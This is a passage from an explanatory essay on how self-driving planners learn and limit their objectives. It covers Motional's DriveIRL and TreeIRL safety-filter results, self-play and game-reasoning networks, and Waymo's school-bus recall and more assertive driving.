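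Phan-Minh and colleagues used 182,032 recordings of skilled drivers driving Motional's own car. Each recording lasted 11 seconds, for a total of about 556 hours, and they trained on three fifths of the recordings. They removed recordings with lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. The learned reward therefore contains little about merging. It also reflects how a professional drives, which may not be how a passenger wants to be driven.

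DriveIRL predicts other cars' movements with a standard car-following formula, without estimating what their drivers want, and assumes that pedestrians keep their speed and direction.

### How the safety filter works

The filter removes a path if the car could not follow it for one second and then still stop safely. It assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes at 3.5 m/s² and that the car, after that second, brakes at 2.5 m/s². The distance between them must stay at or above 1.5 metres.

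Suppose the self-driving car and the vehicle ahead are both travelling at 10 m/s, and the vehicle ahead stops after 14.3 metres. If the car keeps its speed for another second before braking, it covers 10 metres in that second and 20 more while braking, ignoring the time its brakes take to build up. It needs a gap of at least 17.2 metres to do this. If the gap is smaller, the filter removes that path, however highly the network would have scored it.

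The safety check also affected what the network learned. The expert's exact path is never among the candidates, so the network learns from the closest candidate. When the researchers let it learn from candidates that might be unsafe, collisions rose from 0.1% to 3.6% of simulated scenarios.

In a separate test on 3,000 scenarios, adding the filter to the finished planner reduced the collision rate from 0.3% to 0.1%, but the car made slightly less progress. The other vehicles in these simulations replayed their recorded paths, so they could not react to the car.

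On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 of 11 miles. The operator took over twice because of undesired behaviour, and otherwise only in areas where a takeover was mandatory. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the operator took over only in the mandatory areas. These distances are too short to show that the filter made the difference. In later tests, DriveIRL with the filter needed a safety takeover every 6.8 miles on average. If takeovers come at random, a car with that average would complete 6.9 miles without one about 36% of the time.

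### From DriveIRL to TreeIRL

Those later tests used Motional's next planner, described in *TreeIRL* (Tomov, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It kept the learned scorer, retrained on 1,360 hours of expert driving, but replaced the generator with a search. The search tries sequences of braking and acceleration over the next eight seconds, explores the better ones further, and passes 100 candidates to the scorer.

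The search needs its own reward, which the engineers wrote by hand. This reward penalizes coming within one metre of the vehicle ahead 20 times as heavily as driving 5 m/s below the speed limit for the same time.

The researchers compared four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver on board:

| | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
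| Miles driven | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.7 | 1.4 | 6.8 | 17.9 |
| Miles per takeover after a cut-in | No takeovers | 5.4 | 44.0 | No takeovers |
| Miles per report of driving too slowly | No reports | 5.9 | 2.8 | 134.2 |

The filter reduced DriveIRL's takeovers per mile by almost 80% but doubled the reports of slow driving. Tomov and colleagues explain that removing the risky paths may leave no comfortable one. The search avoids this by generating paths that suit the situation.

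TreeIRL improved on DriveIRL about twelvefold when all safety takeovers are counted. The TreeIRL paper describes it as close to two orders of magnitude safer, which is true only of takeovers to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead. Safety drivers also took over when they felt unsafe, and re-simulations showed that many of those situations would not have ended in a collision.

The learned reward has a smaller role in TreeIRL than in DriveIRL. The search largely determines whether the car slows down or keeps going, and the learned scorer picks the most humanlike way to do it. Still, the search alone needed more than twice as many takeovers per mile as TreeIRL, so the scorer seems to improve more than just comfort.

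TreeIRL uses the obstacle model, with better predictions, rather than a game. Its search assumes that other vehicles will follow their predicted paths whatever the car does, which saves computing time. The planner controls only the car's speed within its lane, so it never has to predict whether another driver would brake to let it merge.

Motional still publicly describes its robotaxi software as generating paths and ranking them. Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes a ranker trained for safety, comfort and similarity to human driving, followed by reinforcement learning with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Hu gives no weights for these rewards and doesn't mention inverse reinforcement learning, so it is unclear from the article whether the robotaxi still uses the learned reward from 2022.

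Motional's chief executive, Laura Major, said in a January 2026 presentation that the company's approach was "somewhere in the middle" between many specialised models and a single network (Tech Brew, 2026). Motional opened rides to the public in Las Vegas through Uber that March, at first with an operator in the vehicle. According to Motional's *Put to the Test*, the company has since completed outside safety reviews ahead of commercial driverless service.

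### How current systems respond to other drivers

Older systems predict where everyone else will go, then plan around those predictions. Hu describes training one network for both tasks, so that what it learns about how vehicles interact can also improve the plan. Motional's head of autonomy, Balajee Kannan, gave Tech Brew (2025) the example of a car that needs to enter a crowded turning lane. A rule-based planner keeps aiming for the same small gap and gets stuck if someone else takes it, while a learned planner can learn the human habit of moving over early.

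Imitation teaches a car what people usually do, but recordings of human driving contain few dangerous moments. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the planner practises in simulation and receives rewards and penalties. The behaviour of the simulated drivers affects what it learns. Tomov and colleagues note that a planner trained among vehicles that always react may stop guarding against being hit from behind, while one trained among replayed recordings may guard against it too much.

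One solution is self-play, in which copies of the planner also drive the other vehicles. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, uses self-play to generate millions of difficult merges and cut-ins, and notes that driving differs from chess because many vehicles can succeed at once. But copies of a planner may settle on habits that people don't share. Motional built its own version of Gigaflow, a planner trained by self-play, and tested it on Las Vegas recordings. This version stayed within the comfort limits in 38% of its drives, compared with 98% for TreeIRL. Motional had no access to the original code, so the original Gigaflow may do better.

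In *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles*, Major (2025) says that Motional combines self-play with imitation of expert drivers. She also explains that the mix of training data affects how assertive the car becomes. Too many scenes in which other drivers act unexpectedly make the car overly cautious, and the wrong training may make it drive smoothly and assertively but without enough caution.

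The merge example shows how this could happen. Suppose 95% of drivers are attentive and brake with probability 0.9, while the rest are distracted and brake with probability 0.2. About 87% brake overall, so merging is worth 1.6 points on average. If the engineers train the network on as many distracted drivers as attentive ones, it will learn that only 55% brake, and the car will wait even though the reward hasn't changed.

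This makes a car's objective hard for outsiders to determine, even if they know the reward. Neither Hu nor Major says how much weight Motional's software gives to delaying another driver. They also don't mention learning what an individual passenger wants, which some of the preference-tuned research models attempt.

The planning literature adds little about the other driver. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) finds that most studies treat other road users as part of the environment. Researchers can train several decision-makers together, but the number of combined situations grows rapidly as more are added.

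### Game reasoning inside a network

Zhiyu Huang, Haochen Liu and Chen Lv built level-k reasoning into a neural network in *GameFormer* (2023). The network is a transformer, the type behind most language models. Its first part turns the map and the recent movements of all vehicles into a shared description of the scene. At level 0, its second part uses that description to predict a set of possible paths for each vehicle. Level 1 predicts them again, taking into account the other vehicles' level-0 paths, and each further level does the same using the paths from the level before it. The car's own plan is one of the predicted paths.

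In the level-k model of the merge, the driver's choice alternates between holding his speed and braking with each level. GameFormer avoids this because it is trained to bring its predictions at every level closer to what the vehicles actually did, so further levels refine the prediction instead of reversing it. The network also doesn't need to estimate how many steps a particular driver reasons or learn a reward for him.

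In his doctoral thesis, *Learning-enabled Decision-making for Autonomous Driving*, Huang (2023) reports leading accuracy in predicting several vehicles at once. He tested his planner on recordings and in simulation, including on the nuPlan benchmark, to which Motional contributed its Las Vegas data. *Driving is a Game* (2025) presents a later planner that combines prediction and planning through repeated best responses.

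GameFormer learns which paths occur together in recorded traffic, so it inherits the recordings' bias towards merges that people judged safe. Huang's thesis also presents a network that predicts how others would respond to each action the car might take. A planner needs these predictions, but the network learns to make them from the same kind of recordings.

### When a courtesy overrode a stop sign

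In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for school buses and then drove on while the buses' red lights were still flashing or their stop arms were still out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that covers 3,067 vehicles.

The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to make room.

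Waymo doesn't disclose how its software weighs these aims, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose the car loses 10 points for passing the bus and 20 for blocking a priority vehicle. It then drives on whenever its software estimates a probability above 50% that it is blocking one. If the old software estimated 20% and the new software estimates 70%, the car would stay with the old software and drive on with the new.

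The change in prediction triggered the behaviour, but better predictions alone would not have fully fixed it, because a car that really is blocking a bus must still wait until the bus has withdrawn its stop arm. The priorities were therefore already wrong before August, and the old predictions had hidden the error. Waymo reordered the priorities so that staying stopped for a school bus now comes before making room. It is unclear from the filing whether the original order was learned or written by hand.

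Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this behaviour. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Some of those five may have involved cars not yet updated.

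A later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The board's preliminary findings suggest that the car had the right priority but received wrong information about the scene.

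A car could allow for mistakes by its assistants, as it can for mistakes by a passenger. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to the signals being active, and assistants give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active should still be 28%, which is far too high for the car to proceed. The record doesn't give the real car's level of certainty or show how it weighed the reply.

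### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo also changed its cars' driving style on purpose. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director there, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). He said this was necessary to expand in busy San Francisco, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive. Other drivers may also take advantage of cautious cars.

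This is the clearest public evidence that a robotaxi company deliberately adjusts how its cars balance their own progress against other people's, but it doesn't show how. Waymo could have made its cars set off sooner by changing a reward, the training data, the predictions or a set of rules.

The individual incidents in the article are weaker evidence about the objective. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car after it made a U-turn at a junction where a sign forbade it. The car may have missed the sign, had a faulty map or given the rule too little weight, and Ludwick would not comment on particular cases. A pedestrian complained that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had passed in front of it. That fits a change in priorities better, but one person's account can't establish it.

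Waymo also reports that its cars have 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, compared with human drivers. That figure doesn't isolate the effect of the new style, because it doesn't compare the cars before and after the change.

### What the car may be uncertain about

On a public road, a company can let its car stay uncertain about what the passenger wants, as in an assistance game, only within limits. If S is the set of paths that are lawful and pass the safety check, the car should choose

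the path in S with the highest expected reward under its belief about the passenger

The car never considers a path outside S, whatever the passenger does. If it instead treated waiting for a school bus as a preference to learn, and a passenger who was late complained at every bus, the car would gradually learn that she wanted to drive past. That inference might be accurate, but the rule protects the children, so she can't waive it.

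A fixed limit also makes testing easier. A company tests a software release before putting it on thousands of cars, and if the objective changed with every passenger, the company would have to test the whole range of possible objectives. A filter like DriveIRL's simplifies this testing because its check does not use the learned score. The same check applies to a hurried passenger and a cautious one, so the car can safely remain uncertain about which it is carrying.

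But the law does not always give a single answer. In Ludwick's example, a delivery truck blocks a lane beside a double yellow line, and the car must neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic. Waymo's cars now go around the truck, as a human driver would. Someone had to decide which rule the car should break, and the preferences of a passenger in a hurry are a poor basis for that decision.

A fixed safety layer also needs assumptions about other drivers. DriveIRL's filter checks only the distance to the vehicle ahead, which is enough for a car that stays in its lane, but a merging car also needs a check on the driver behind. Suppose it merges at 20 m/s, 20 metres ahead of a driver doing 25 m/s. If the engineers assume that the driver won't brake, the filter predicts a collision after four seconds and rejects the merge, like the obstacle planner that never finds a gap. If they assume that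 the driver brakes at 1 m/s² after one second, the gap shrinks to 2.5 metres and the merge passes the same 1.5-metre test. Engineers have to choose that braking rate before the learned objective is applied, which means predicting how other drivers will react and deciding how much braking the car may impose on them.
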